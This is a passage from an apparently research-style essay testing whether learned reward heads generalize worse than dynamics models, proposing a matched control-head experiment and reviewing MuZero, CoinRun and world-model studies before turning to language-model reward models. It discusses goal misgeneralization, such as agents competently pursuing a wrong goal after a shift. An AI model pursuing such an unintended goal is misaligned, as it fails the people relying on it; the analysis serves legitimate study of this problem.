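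The objection doesn't work if the experimenter chose to make reward labels scarce. In most games and simulators, a program can easily compute the reward for any state, so if a reward head gets only 2,000 useful labels, that is because of how the experimenter set up the task. Its failure would illustrate the thesis only if the ratio of reward labels to dynamics data were similar in the systems the thesis is about, and someone would have to measure that.

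If the thesis includes scarcity, Agent A's failure would support it, but so would the failure of any part that learns about something rare, and the remedy would be more feedback. The same failure can't also be evidence that goals are harder to learn than facts for some deeper reason. Agent B's failure comes closer to supporting that deeper claim, because more feedback of the same kind would not fix its reward head. But the claim also requires that such confusions make goals harder to learn than equally rare facts, and neither agent's curve can show that.

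## Designing a test that separates the thesis from its rivals

Agent B's reward head failed no matter how many labels it received. Goals may be harder to learn than facts, or the labels may have fit a wrong rule as well as they fit the right one. An experimenter can test which explanation is right by giving the same agent a control head that predicts an unrewarded fact as rare as the reward, as hard to predict, and as easy to confuse with something else. If the control head fails just as badly under the shift, the reward head's failure comes from the data, not the objective.

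The parts of such a test exist, but no published study seems to have combined them, so the full design is a proposal. *RoboScape-R* (2025) comes closest. It compared several sources of reward for training robot policies, including a hand-written rule, a world model and a learned proxy. In new scenes, the rule and the world model still gave useful rewards, but the proxy, which had not been trained on those scenes, gave meaningless ones. In a task with an unfamiliar object, a garlic bulb, only the policy trained on the world model's rewards succeeded. The paper credits the world model's massive training data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of what a model predicts from the effect of how much data it learned from. It also includes no unrewarded signal.

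### Turning the thesis into predictions

Plotting error against label count can already test the claim that goals generalize worse because feedback about them is scarce. Testing the stronger claim requires a separate prediction that, with equally many and equally informative labels, a head that predicts the reward loses more accuracy under a distribution shift than a head that predicts an unrewarded fact.

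A reward head that fails before the dynamics model doesn't confirm this prediction, since ambiguous training data can produce the same result. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves for an idealized case that when the training situations cannot distinguish two goals, training can produce an agent that models its environment correctly but pursues the wrong goal in other situations. The proof gives no probability for this outcome.

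The table compares the strong thesis with five rivals. "Gap" means the accuracy the reward or value head loses under the shift minus the accuracy the dynamics model loses. In the last column, the experimenter replaces the reward head with the true reward function and retrains the value head.

| Explanation | Match the label counts | Widen coverage, with coins still beside walls | Place some coins away from walls | Supply the true reward |
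|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong thesis | gap remains | gap remains | gap remains | value error shrinks |
| Sparser labels | gap closes | little change | little change | value error shrinks |
| Narrower coverage | gap remains | gap closes | gap closes only if these were the missing cases | value error shrinks in part |
| Unidentifiable reward | gap remains | gap remains | gap closes | value error shrinks |
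| Knowledge error inside the value | gap remains | gap shrinks if predictions of events improve | little change | value error remains |
| Choice of unit | gap changes size or direction with the unit | same | same | same |

Poor data coverage can also hurt the dynamics model. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests world models on object positions and actions that each fall within the range of the training data, but in combinations that expert demonstrations rarely contain. Models of several designs consistently failed on these combinations. The test therefore has to evaluate the dynamics model and the reward head on the same mix of combinations.

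In the table, the gap survives all of the first three changes only under the strong thesis, a knowledge error, or a badly chosen unit. The last column exposes a knowledge error. A surviving gap could also come from an unlisted rival, but a control head allows a direct test of a prediction made by the thesis.

### General value functions

A general value function predicts the discounted future total of any signal the experimenter chooses, not just the reward. For a signal $C$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a policy $\pi$, *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) defines it in the same way as an ordinary value:

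$$v^{C,\gamma,\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[C_1 + \gamma C_2 + \gamma^2 C_3 + \dots\right]$$

If $C$ is the reward, the function is the usual value function. If $C$ is 1 whenever the character touches a gem and 0 otherwise, the function gives the expected discounted number of gem touches, which is one entry of the successor features. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next step counts, so the function predicts an immediate event, as a reward head does. Standard reinforcement learning methods can learn all of these, because only the signal differs.

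*Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011) used this machinery to store a robot's general knowledge. It also lets the experimenter choose when to stop summing the signal and what value to add at the end. For example, in a game with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, a signal of 1 per move, with nothing added at the end, makes the value function predict how many moves remain. On the robot, one predictor learned to estimate the time until the robot would reach an obstacle, and another learned to estimate how long it would take to stop. The second predictor adjusted its estimates when the researchers moved the robot from carpet to a position with its wheels in the air, and again when they moved it to a wooden floor.

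Sutton and colleagues describe what these predictors learn as something like declarative facts. They use the name "control demon" only for a learner that chooses actions to maximize its signal. The control head in this test only makes predictions, so it corresponds to their "prediction demon".

Researchers already add predictors of this kind to agents to improve the shared representation. *Learning State Representations from Random Deep Action-conditional Predictions* (2021) found that randomly chosen signals worked about as well as the best hand-designed ones. Candidate signals are therefore easy to generate, but most would be poor controls. For example, the extra signals in *The Value-Improvement Path* (2020) had the same range of values as the reward but were much less sparse, so a head trained on them would have had an easier task.

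### Matching the control to the reward

The test could use a simplified CoinRun in which coins earn the reward and always lie beside the end wall. The experimenter adds gems, which earn nothing and always lie beside a blue pillar. The agent should touch coins and gems about equally often, for example once every 500 steps each. The two kinds of touch should be equally visible on screen, and the two heads should reach about the same accuracy from the same number of labels.

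The pillar matters as much as the label count because it gives the control head a shortcut that, like the reward head's, works in training and fails under the shift. Without it, the reward head might fail more often than the control head because the wall misled only the reward head.

Research on probes offers a precedent. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each probe a second task with random labels, which the probe had to learn by itself because the network's knowledge could not help. The difference between the probe's accuracies on the real and random tasks, its selectivity, indicates how much of the result comes from the network. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) is a closer precedent. A probe in that study could score well just by recognizing a state's position in a chain of reasoning,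 since earlier positions succeeded more often. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label while preserving the overall success rate. This matches both the rate and the suspected shortcut, as the gem and pillar do.

The control for the reward test has to be a real regularity that can carry over to new levels. Random labels wouldn't work, because a head can only memorize them.

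A control can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) assigned a random part of speech to each distinct word, and its new probing method reached 74.48 per cent accuracy on this control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. This small gap made the method the least selective of those compared, but other tests in the paper showed the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a probe cannot use anything in the representation to predict random labels. An experimenter should therefore use several control objects, because a single gem might be unusually easy or hard for reasons nobody noticed.

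### The design, step by step

1. Write down the predictions, the unit and the threshold for failure before training any agent.
2. Build levels that contain both objects. Train, for example, 20 agents, and reward coins in ten of them and gems in the other ten.
3. Give each agent a reward head and a control head of the same size. Add a control value head that uses the same policy and discount factor as the value head. Let training signals from both kinds of head shape the shared representation, or block both.
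4. Compute the reward and control labels for the same stored transitions, and leave out labels for the commoner event until the counts match. Check on fresh training levels that the heads are equally accurate, and repeat the training with at least two other label counts.
5. Freeze the agents and apply one kind of shift at a time, at several strengths. In a layout shift, move the coin away from the wall and the gem away from the pillar by the same distance.
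6. Measure the accuracy of every part in one unit.
7. Record what the agents do, and check whether they competently pursue a wrong goal.

Step 3 needs its own check, because training agents to make extra predictions can improve their representations. Training a few agents without the control heads would show whether adding them changed the reward head's errors.

#### How strongly training separates the cues

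The experimenter can also vary how often training separates the cues. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing a substitute goal in that level can reduce the agent's reward. It proves that a policy that fully pursues the substitute can count as adequately trained if the share of distinguishing levels in training is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best average return.

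Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, training stops within 0.01 of the best average return, and 1 per cent of the training levels are distinguishing. If 90 per cent of the test levels are distinguishing and pursuing the substitute goal can lower the return by more than 0.8 in each, a policy that meets the training criterion can still lose more than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average after the shift. Training agents with 0, 0.5, 2 and 10 per cent distinguishing levels, for both coins and gems, would show whether the reward head needs more of these levels than the control head does. With 20 agents per percentage, this takes 80 training runs.

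#### One unit for every part

Both heads predict whether an event will happen, so the experimenter can scale the reward to 0 or 1 and score each head by its skill:

$$S = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the head}}{\text{mean squared error of always predicting the event's average rate}}$$

A perfect head scores 1, and a head that does no better than predicting the average rate scores 0. To put the dynamics model on the same scale, the experimenter trains a detector to recognize coin and gem touches in encoded states, applies it to the states that the dynamics model predicts, and scores the result with the same formula. The test levels should contain coin and gem touches equally often, because the average rate is the baseline.

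The quantity of interest is how much more skill the reward head loses than the control head. Rewarding coins in half of the agents and gems in the other half separates this effect from the difficulty of the objects. Agents follow some features more readily than others, as Brown and Young found, so two objects are unlikely to be equally easy. Suppose the heads lose these amounts of skill under a shift (the numbers are invented):

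| | Coin | Gem |
|---|---|---|
| Object earns the reward | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Object is the control | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Among agents rewarded for coins, the reward head loses 0.55 and the control head 0.40, a difference of 0.15. Among agents rewarded for gems, the reward head loses 0.45 and the control head 0.50, a difference of −0.05. The average of the two differences, 0.05, is the effect of being the reward. An experimenter who rewarded only coins would have reported an effect three times as large.

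### How being the reward could make a difference

If both heads learn from the same stored data with matched labels, their learning problems are the same, and calling one output a reward doesn't change that. So if the strong thesis is true of a reward head, the reason must be how the rest of the agent uses that head's output.

A policy that seeks coins collects many examples of approaching coins in one way and few of approaching them in other ways. A planner searches for plans that its reward head scores highly, so it tends to find the cases that the head overrates. It does not search for plans that the control head scores highly, so it is not drawn to that head's errors in the same way. Both effects could make a reward head less reliable in use than an equally accurate control head.

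To check the matching, experimenters can train one group of agents only on data from random exploration and score the heads on test states that no planner chose. Averaged over both sets of agents, the effect of being the reward should then be close to zero. If it isn't, the matching is probably flawed. They can then compare agents that collected their own data, scoring the heads on the states that the planner considers. If the effect appears only in this second comparison, it comes from the agent's use of the head rather than from a general difficulty in representing goals.

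### Wrong goal or plain incompetence

A large drop in the reward head's skill may cause the agent to pursue the wrong object efficiently or to wander. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) offers a way to measure the difference from behaviour alone, and Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralization on it.

The method compares two kinds of description of the same actions. A "device" reacts to its inputs by a fixed rule, and an "agent" acts to reach some goal. Let $M_d$ be the probability that a weighted mixture of many devices gives to the observed actions, and $M_g$ the probability that a mixture of goal-seekers gives to them. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

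$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

Orseau and colleagues tested this in a grid world with four coloured balloons. Each device's move depended on its last move and the type of cell in front of it. Each goal-seeker headed for one balloon, with some probability of a wrong move at every step. The researchers controlled the moving object themselves and computed how well each description fitted its path. They measured fit as the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under that description, so lower numbers are better.

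| Path | Fit as a device | Fit as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, with probability 0.92 |

Each point of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so the straight path favours the agent description by roughly 940 to 1. The slow path also counts as goal-directed, because the balloon was hard to reach and a reactive rule would rarely have got there.

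The random path shows a weakness in the test. Guessing uniformly among four moves would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either description, so the 0.92 means only that the device mixture fitted slightly less badly. The experimenter should add uniform guessing as a third description to detect incompetence.

The result also depends on which goals and devices the experimenter allows. In one example from Orseau and colleagues, a path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device description scored 64.5 and goal-seekers with fixed goals scored 92.1, where lower is better. When the goal could change along the way, the goal-seekers scored 30.3 and fit better than the device description. An agent that always runs right, as in CoinRun, could be easy to describe as a simple device, even though its behaviour is the standard example of goal misgeneralization.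 For the coin and gem test, the list of goals should include the coin, the gem, the wall and the pillar, and the devices should be too simple to encode a whole route.

Langosco and colleagues warn that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that sensible prior weights for the goals are hard to choose. Later measures avoid some of these problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) measures how well one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal, with whatever degree of rationality gives the best prediction. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares how likely the policy is under two ways of sampling policies, one more goal-directed than the other.

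A simpler record will often be enough. Brown and Young recorded each agent's first choice of object and how often it reached neither object within 200 steps. In the proposed test, many first visits to the bare wall would indicate a wrong goal, and many episodes in which the agent reaches none of the candidate goals would indicate incompetence. Shah and colleagues use a stricter standard, requiring a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task before they attribute a goal.

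The agent must also have been able to reach the coin. For a planner, the experimenter can check this by supplying the true reward function and seeing whether the agent now reaches the coin using the same dynamics model. Zhao points out that agents that set their own targets complicate this, because judging whether a target is reachable requires understanding how to get there, which is itself a capability. An agent that ignores the coin because it wrongly judges it unreachable would look as if it had the wrong goal.

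### How much a control head adds

A small calculation shows why the control head is worth including. Suppose that either the strong thesis or sparse labels explains the failure, and that the two are equally likely before the test. The probability of the thesis after the test is then the probability of the result under the thesis, divided by the sum of the result's probabilities under the two explanations. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

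| Result | Probability under the thesis | Probability under sparse labels | Belief in the thesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward head fails before the dynamics model | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Reward head fails more than its matched control | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| Reward head does not fail more than its matched control | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.31 |

Seeing a reward head fail before its dynamics model barely changes the odds in favor of the thesis, because sparse labels would produce the same failure nearly as often. The result of the comparison with the control is six times as likely if the thesis is true as it is if sparse labels are the cause. It would take about 15 independent reports of the ordinary failure to shift the odds as much. Actual reports share environments and methods, so 15 of them would shift the odds less.

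The 0.86 depends on a good match. Suppose the experimenter forgets the pillar, so that only the reward head has a misleading cue. An unidentifiable reward would then also make the reward head likely to fail more than the control, say with probability 0.6. If the three explanations start out equally likely, the probability of the thesis rises only from 0.33 to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.6), or 0.46, the same as for an unidentifiable reward.

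### Results against the thesis, and what the test would leave open

The strong thesis would lose most of its support if the reward and control heads both failed badly under the same shifts, and by about the same amount, in agents that collected their own data and planned with their reward heads. The experimenter would need to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter. If that limit is 0.1 in skill, the measured range of differences across the 20 agents should lie entirely below 0.1. The evidence against the thesis would be stronger if the control head failed more than the reward head, or if the dynamics model's predictions of coin and gem touches failed at a weaker shift than the reward head did.

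If extra labels close the gap, as they did for Agent A, the results support only the weaker claim about scarce feedback. If no head fails at any shift strength, the shifts were too mild to test the thesis.

Even a positive result could reflect a difference in difficulty, since two heads with equal training accuracy may rely on different details of the image. Using several control objects would reduce this risk but not remove it. The experiment also wouldn't test the arguments from the complexity of human values and from self-correction, because the reward is a simple event and the agents are frozen.

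The method fits planners like PlaNet best, because a Dreamer agent acts through its policy, which has no unrewarded counterpart. Sutton and colleagues did train eight policies in parallel from 100,000 steps of random spinning, but they trained each one to maximize a different sensor reading, so each policy had its reading as a goal. Training a policy on gem touches in the same way would only produce a second agent with a goal, and the experiment would still lack a control.

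## Published results put through the checks

The coin and gem test is still a proposal, so for now the evidence on the thesis comes from experiments run for other purposes. Two results already discussed fail the first check because the CoinRun agents had no dynamics model and the reward heads in the DreamSmooth study missed rewards before any shift occurred. The studies below come closer, because each involves a learned dynamics model and some change in conditions.

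### New levels and new tasks

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested MuZero on two kinds of generalization. They tested "procedural" generalization on the 16 Procgen games, where the agent meets new levels of a familiar game and the rules for movement and reward stay the same. They tested "task" generalization, where the reward function is new, on Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm.

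They also added self-supervised losses, whose targets come from observations rather than rewards. One version of the agent learned to reconstruct images, a contrastive version learned to tell the actual next frame from unrelated frames, and a third learned to predict its own later internal states. Each loss gives MuZero's dynamics function a direct training signal, which it otherwise lacks.

The extra losses helped in Procgen. After training on 500 levels of each game, ordinary MuZero scored 0.50 on new levels, on a scale where 0 and 1 are a game's reference minimum and maximum. The three extended versions scored 0.57, 0.63 and 0.64. In Meta-World the extra losses helped much less. These are the success rates, in per cent, of agents that trained on ten tasks:

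| Agent | The ten training tasks | New tasks, without further training | New tasks, after 10 million steps of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 97.6 | 26.5 | 94.1 |
| with image reconstruction | 97.8 | 25.0 | 97.5 |
| with the contrastive loss | 78.1 | 17.0 | 60.0 |
| with prediction of its own states | 82.5 | 17.8 | 51.3 |
| Model-free agent of similar design | 85.2 | 6.8 | 80.1 |

A supporter of the thesis can read this as a split between knowledge and goals, because better training of the dynamics helped when only the levels changed but not when the goal changed. Anand and colleagues conclude that "having access to a good world model is not always sufficient for good generalization".

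#### Whether an unseen reward can test a goal

The Meta-World result cannot show that a learned goal failed to generalize, because training gave no information about the new reward. If an arm that learned to push a block still pushes it when the test rewards pulling, its learned goal has generalized. A fair test would use the same reward rule in training and testing.

Another Meta-World benchmark comes closer to that condition. The arm has to reach, push, or pick up and place an object, as in training, but with goals it has not seen. MuZero succeeded in 100 per cent of tests on all three tasks. This agent received the simulator's state instead of images. The description of the test mentions 10 million steps of fine-tuning, so the result may not be pure transfer.

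MuZero did have one way to find out about a new task. Anand and colleagues gave the Meta-World agents their past rewards as an input, along with the last 15 observations, so an agent could in principle try something and infer the task from what it earned. Their explanations for the weak transfer take this into account:

- the training data favours the training tasks, so the model may be too inaccurate elsewhere to plan with;
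- the losses that shape the model depend on the training tasks, so it may over-represent the features that mattered there;
- the agent has to discover the new reward by exploring, even if it already knows the dynamics;
- 15 frames may be too short a memory for working out the task.

The first two explanations are about knowledge and coverage, the third is about missing information, and the fourth is about memory. None of them is about a fragile learned goal. The experiment can't show which is right, because it reports success rates but not separate errors for the dynamics, rewards and values.

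The practice runs don't settle this either, because practice trains every part of the agent at once. It would be more informative to freeze the dynamics function and retrain only the reward, value and policy outputs. If that restored most of the performance, what the agent had lacked would be information about the new reward. In the benchmark with 45 training tasks, practice improved the model-free agent from 10.8 to 78.1 per cent and MuZero from 17.7 to 76.7 per cent, so MuZero's learned model gave it no lasting advantage on the new tasks there.

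#### What the Procgen scores show

The Procgen half of the study is a fairer test, because the reward rule doesn't change. Anand and colleagues varied the number of training levels:

| Training levels per game | MuZero, training score | MuZero, new levels | With image reconstruction, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
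| unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

MuZero's training score barely moved, while its score on new levels rose almost tenfold. Coverage therefore explains most of the failure on new levels. The rows for 10 and 100 levels each come from a single training run, but the trend is large. These scores don't show which part of the agent failed.

With 500 training levels, MuZero scored 0.98 on CoinRun's training levels and 0.64 on new ones. In the standard game, the coin is at the right-hand end of the new levels too, so an agent that had only learned to run right would still collect it. Goal misgeneralization of this kind therefore can't explain the drop, which must have other causes, such as unfamiliar obstacles or backgrounds.

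The study contains some direct evidence about dynamics. Anand and colleagues trained a separate decoder to draw images from MuZero's internal states, without letting the decoder influence those states. In the game Chaser, images decoded from ordinary MuZero showed the character's position at the current step but not its precise position five steps ahead. Images from the version with image reconstruction still showed where the character was five steps ahead, but both versions scored 0.24 on new levels. In Climber, the other game they examined this way, reconstruction raised the score from 0.42 to 0.76. This evidence comes from a few pictures in two games, so it can't replace a measurement of dynamics error.

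### MuZero's errors on unfamiliar plans

The MuZero study by He looks relevant to the thesis because it reports a "value prediction error" that grows for policies unlike the one that collected the data. A supporter could take this to mean that the agent's estimate of what is good breaks down away from the training data. The definition of the error makes that reading doubtful. For a sequence of $h$ actions starting at time $t$, it is

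$$\left|\;\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} \;-\; \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\;\right|$$

where $r$ is the reward that the environment pays and $u$ is the reward that MuZero's model predicts along the same actions. The value head does not appear in the formula. The error measures the model's transitions and reward predictions together, over at most 10 steps in the main experiments.

He trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. Even for the agent's own policy, the error grew with the horizon, though it was close to zero over short horizons. He then evaluated every possible action sequence of a fixed length (in Cart Pole, all 256 sequences of eight left or right pushes). In all three environments, the error was larger for sequences the agent's policy was less likely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the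 policy became more deterministic.

In a further experiment, He used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the policy from another. Each model was most accurate for the policy of its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors in evaluating later, better policies. An agent with such a model can't easily find the better policy by planning, because the model doesn't predict that the policy is good. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where the horizon was only five steps.

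#### Objective, knowledge or coverage

It is hard to call this a failure of the objective, because the reward rule stayed the same. In Cart Pole, the agent normally earns 1 point for every step on which the pole stays up. If the model predicts eight points for a sequence that earns five, it has most likely misjudged when the pole will fall, which is an error about events. But MuZero's internal state might be right and its reward output wrong, and the summed error can't rule this out. A decoder like the one Anand and colleagues used would help by showing whether the internal state still contains the pole's angle.

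The cause seems to be limited coverage in the training data. The agent's past policies collected that data, and the model's errors are largest for action sequences those policies rarely chose. The policy's guidance in the tree search partly hides the problem. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the model's errors were smaller on the sequences that guided search simulated than on those that unguided search simulated.

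Because MuZero's model learns transitions only through rewards, values and policies, it gets the same sparse kind of supervision as a reward head. He suggests, without testing it, that models that learn to reconstruct images may generalize better when data is limited because their training signal is richer. The Procgen gains from self-supervised losses fit this suggestion. If it is right, a dynamics model generalizes poorly when its training signal is poor, just as a reward head does. Sparse labels would then be a better explanation for reward head failures than the difference between goals and facts.

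He also replaced the learned model with the true simulator, as other researchers have done to locate failures, but this changes both the transitions and the rewards at once.

### Dynamics models under changed physics

Dynamics models often fail when the physics changes, which looks like evidence against the thesis. Lee and colleagues trained planning agents on simulated tasks whose physical constants varied within a set range, then tested them outside it. For Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, they scaled the body's mass by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 in training, by 0.4, 0.5, 1.5 and 1.6 in the moderate test, and by 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8 in the extreme test. They scaled the joint damping by the same factors.

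The table gives average returns over five runs. The ensemble is a group of dynamics models whose predictions the planner combines. The context encoder gives the dynamics models a summary of the agent's most recent transitions. PPO is the model-free method from the CoinRun experiments.

| Task | Agent | Training range | Moderate test | Extreme test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | ensemble | 4,347 | 2,020 | 1,422 |
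| Half-Cheetah | ensemble with context encoder | 8,264 | 7,087 | 4,662 |
| Half-Cheetah | PPO | 2,043 | 808 | 574 |
| Cart Pole | ensemble | 194 | 171 | 143 |
| Cart Pole | ensemble with context encoder | 196 | 187 | 149 |
| Cart Pole | PPO | 200 | 199 | 188 |

The ensemble lost about two thirds of its return in the extreme Half-Cheetah test. Lee and colleagues also plotted prediction error against body mass and found that the ensemble's predictions quickly became unreliable outside the training range, while the version with the context encoder kept its error tolerable. The losses varied by task. On a Half-Cheetah with one disabled joint, the ensemble did slightly better in the moderate test than in training. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the published list puts the masses farther from the training range in the moderate test instead of the extreme one, so the two labels may be swapped.

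Some of the lost return may have nothing to do with the models, because a heavier body may run more slowly. A planner with the true dynamics would show the best possible return at each mass, but the table doesn't include one. The agent with the context encoder earned 3,240 points more than the plain ensemble in the extreme test, so at least that much of the ensemble's shortfall was avoidable.

#### Why these failures do not refute the thesis

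Lee and colleagues gave their planners the true reward function, so there was no reward head to compare with the dynamics model. A reward head would probably have done well in this test. In Half-Cheetah, the reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for effort, and this rule doesn't depend on the body's mass. A head that had learned the rule would stay accurate as long as speeds and efforts remained in the range seen in training.

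The dynamics model had no information that the body had become heavier, so a supporter of the thesis can also correctly object that the test was unfair. The objection applies equally to Meta-World, where MuZero's reward predictions could not reflect a task that nobody had rewarded before. Anyone who dismisses the dynamics failures for this reason has to dismiss the task failures too. If both count, the published record contains failures of each kind, and neither kind generally comes first.

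An agent's recent experience can help it with either kind of change. The reward history in the Meta-World agents serves the same purpose as the context encoder, and Anand and colleagues found it particularly helpful in training. Extra training data alone may do little if the model can't infer which conditions apply. When Lee and colleagues widened the range of physics in Cart Pole training, the model with a context encoder generalized better, but the plain model did not improve.

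Guo and colleagues improved on this design by training the summaries of recent experience to be similar when they come from the same physics. They also assumed that the reward function was known. On Half-Cheetah with unseen physics, their agent scored an average of 10,859, against 5,877 for the method of Lee and colleagues and 1,721 for a plain ensemble. In the Pendulum task, a version without one component of their method had lower prediction errors but scored lower on unseen physics. They suspect that it slightly overfitted the training environments. A dynamics model can therefore look better on familiar data but be worse under a shift, which is a reason to measure both.

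#### How much an agent can learn from context

Wang and colleagues give a theoretical account of when recent experience helps a dynamics model. They distinguish two ways for a model to use a context of $T$ past steps in a new environment. It can recognize which training environment the new one resembles and use what it learned there, or it can learn the new environment's transitions from the context itself. For small discrete worlds, they bound the total variation error of each method:

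$$\text{recognition:}\quad \min\left(\frac{\alpha\,(|\mathcal{E}|-1)}{3\sqrt{T}},\; D\right) + B \qquad\qquad \text{learning:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{2\,|O||S||A|\,\log(4|O|/\delta)}{T}}$$

$|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of training environments, $\alpha$ is a constant, $D$ is the largest difference between any two training environments, and $B$ is the error of the best-matching training environment. $|O|$, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, and the second bound holds with probability $1-\delta$ once the context is long enough. More context never removes $B$, so a model that only recognizes environments may stay wrong in a truly new one. The learning bound shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes four times as much context.

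Even in a toy world with 10 states, 10 observations and 2 actions, the learning bound with $\delta = 0.05$ applies only after about 11,800 steps, and at that point it still allows an error of 0.48. Real models may do much better than the bound, but it suggests why a short history gives only partial protection against new physics.

Wang and colleagues leave rewards out of the analysis because one can typically derive them from the state or observation, so the framework would be easy to extend. Rewards can be derived this way if the reward rule is known. In the coin and wall example, the observation shows both objects, but the agent doesn't know which one gives the reward.

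### Recent studies that separate the errors

A direct test of the inference would report dynamics, reward and value errors separately for the same agent under the same shift. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this, but three from 2026 report part of what is needed.

Zhang and colleagues tested a dynamics model on block pushing with gravity. Their planner scored each plan by how close its predicted final state was to the goal state, so it had no reward head. On a flat table, the baseline agent succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts. An agent tested under gravity settings that were not in its training succeeded in 30 per cent. Taken alone, these two figures would suggest that the dynamics model failed severely under the shift.

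However, agents trained and tested with the same gravity succeeded in only 32 per cent of attempts, so the unseen gravity settings account for 2 points of the drop, and the other 62 were lost before any shift. Success stayed at 30 per cent when recordings of the block sliding without any push were added. Zhang and colleagues then changed the training objective so that the model learned to separate motion that happens anyway from motion that the action causes. This raised success to 44 per cent, both for the training gravity and for the unseen settings. The original model therefore had a fault that neither the shift in gravity nor a shortage of data explains.

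In the same study's Ball-in-Cup task, an agent moves a cup to catch a ball on a string. A learned success head, which resembles a reward head, evaluates each imagined attempt. The new training objective cut the dynamics model's multi-step prediction loss from 0.671 to 0.089, but planning success rose only from 36.8 to 42.8 per cent. A supporter of the thesis could argue that the dynamics model is now good and the success head is limiting the agent.

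The evidence is too thin to conclude that the success head failed before the dynamics model. The two losses come from separately trained networks, so their ratio is not a reliable measure of improvement. Zhang and colleagues report no error for the success head, and a limited search for action sequences could also keep success low. They also tested this task without a shift. Still, the setup has both a dynamics model and a learned success head that directs the planner, so it would be worth repeating the test with altered gravity and measuring the error of each part separately.

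The text-game study by Gao and colleagues reports separate figures for its world model and its critic, but the comparison fails the coverage check because the two were trained on different data. It also fails the units check because exact text matches and correct pair rankings are different measures.

Nikulski and colleagues varied rewards and transitions separately in their grid world. Their results fit the thesis when measured by value error but not when measured by action choice. They supplied the true reward weights, so a mistaken belief about the reward could not have caused the errors in either case.

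### The results against the checks

The table lists each result with the checks that matter most for it. "Broken by design" means the shift made it impossible for a frozen part to be right without new information.

| Result | Errors reported by part | Part broken by design | Does a learned reward or value direct the agent? | Labels and coverage matched? | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues, new levels | none, only scores and some decoded images | none | yes, together with the policy | no | coverage explains most of the loss |
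| Anand and colleagues, new tasks | none | reward and value | yes, together with the policy | no | a new reward requires new information |
| He | summed reward predictions, which mix transitions and rewards | none | yes, together with the policy | no | the model is worst on plans that the agent rarely tries |
| Lee and colleagues; Guo and colleagues | dynamics | dynamics | no, the planner has the true reward | not applicable, since there is no reward head | dynamics models fail under new physics, and recent experience helps |
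| Zhang and colleagues, block pushing | dynamics | dynamics | no, the planner measures distance to the goal | not applicable, since there is no reward head | the failure mostly came before the shift |
| Gao and colleagues | world model and critic, in different units | none | yes, the critic ranks actions | no | the critic ranks untried actions poorly |
| Nikulski and colleagues | value, by type of variation | none, the agent receives the true weights | yes, with the true reward weights | not applicable, since the weights are given | the order depends on the measure |

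None of these studies includes a control head. They also don't match labels and coverage across the parts of an agent, and no other published study appears to do so. Among model-based agents, the strongest published support for the thesis is MuZero's weak transfer to new Meta-World tasks, but the reward had changed in that test and no one measured the error of any part of the agent.

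## Whether the comparison carries over to language models

The evidence from MuZero is weak, and it comes from an agent with an identifiable dynamics function and reward output. Step 6 of the inference applies the conclusion to learned systems in general, including the language models behind chatbots. These models predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and most have no dynamics model or reward head that an experimenter could test separately.

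### What plays each part

Developers first pretrain a chatbot's network to predict the next token across a huge collection of text, and the network acquires most of its knowledge of the world at this stage. They then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Many also train a separate reward model, typically a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives each answer a single score. People or other models compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns scores that fit these comparisons, using the same formula that Brown and Young applied to their agents' choices between two objects. If answer A scores 3 and answer B scores 2, the predicted chance that people prefer A is 73 per cent. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

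| Part of a model-based agent | Closest counterpart in a language model | Present after deployment? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | knowledge from pretraining, spread through the network | yes, but not as a separate part |
| Reward head | the separate reward model | usually not |
| Value head | a critic, in some kinds of reinforcement learning | usually not |
| Policy | the whole network after fine-tuning | yes |

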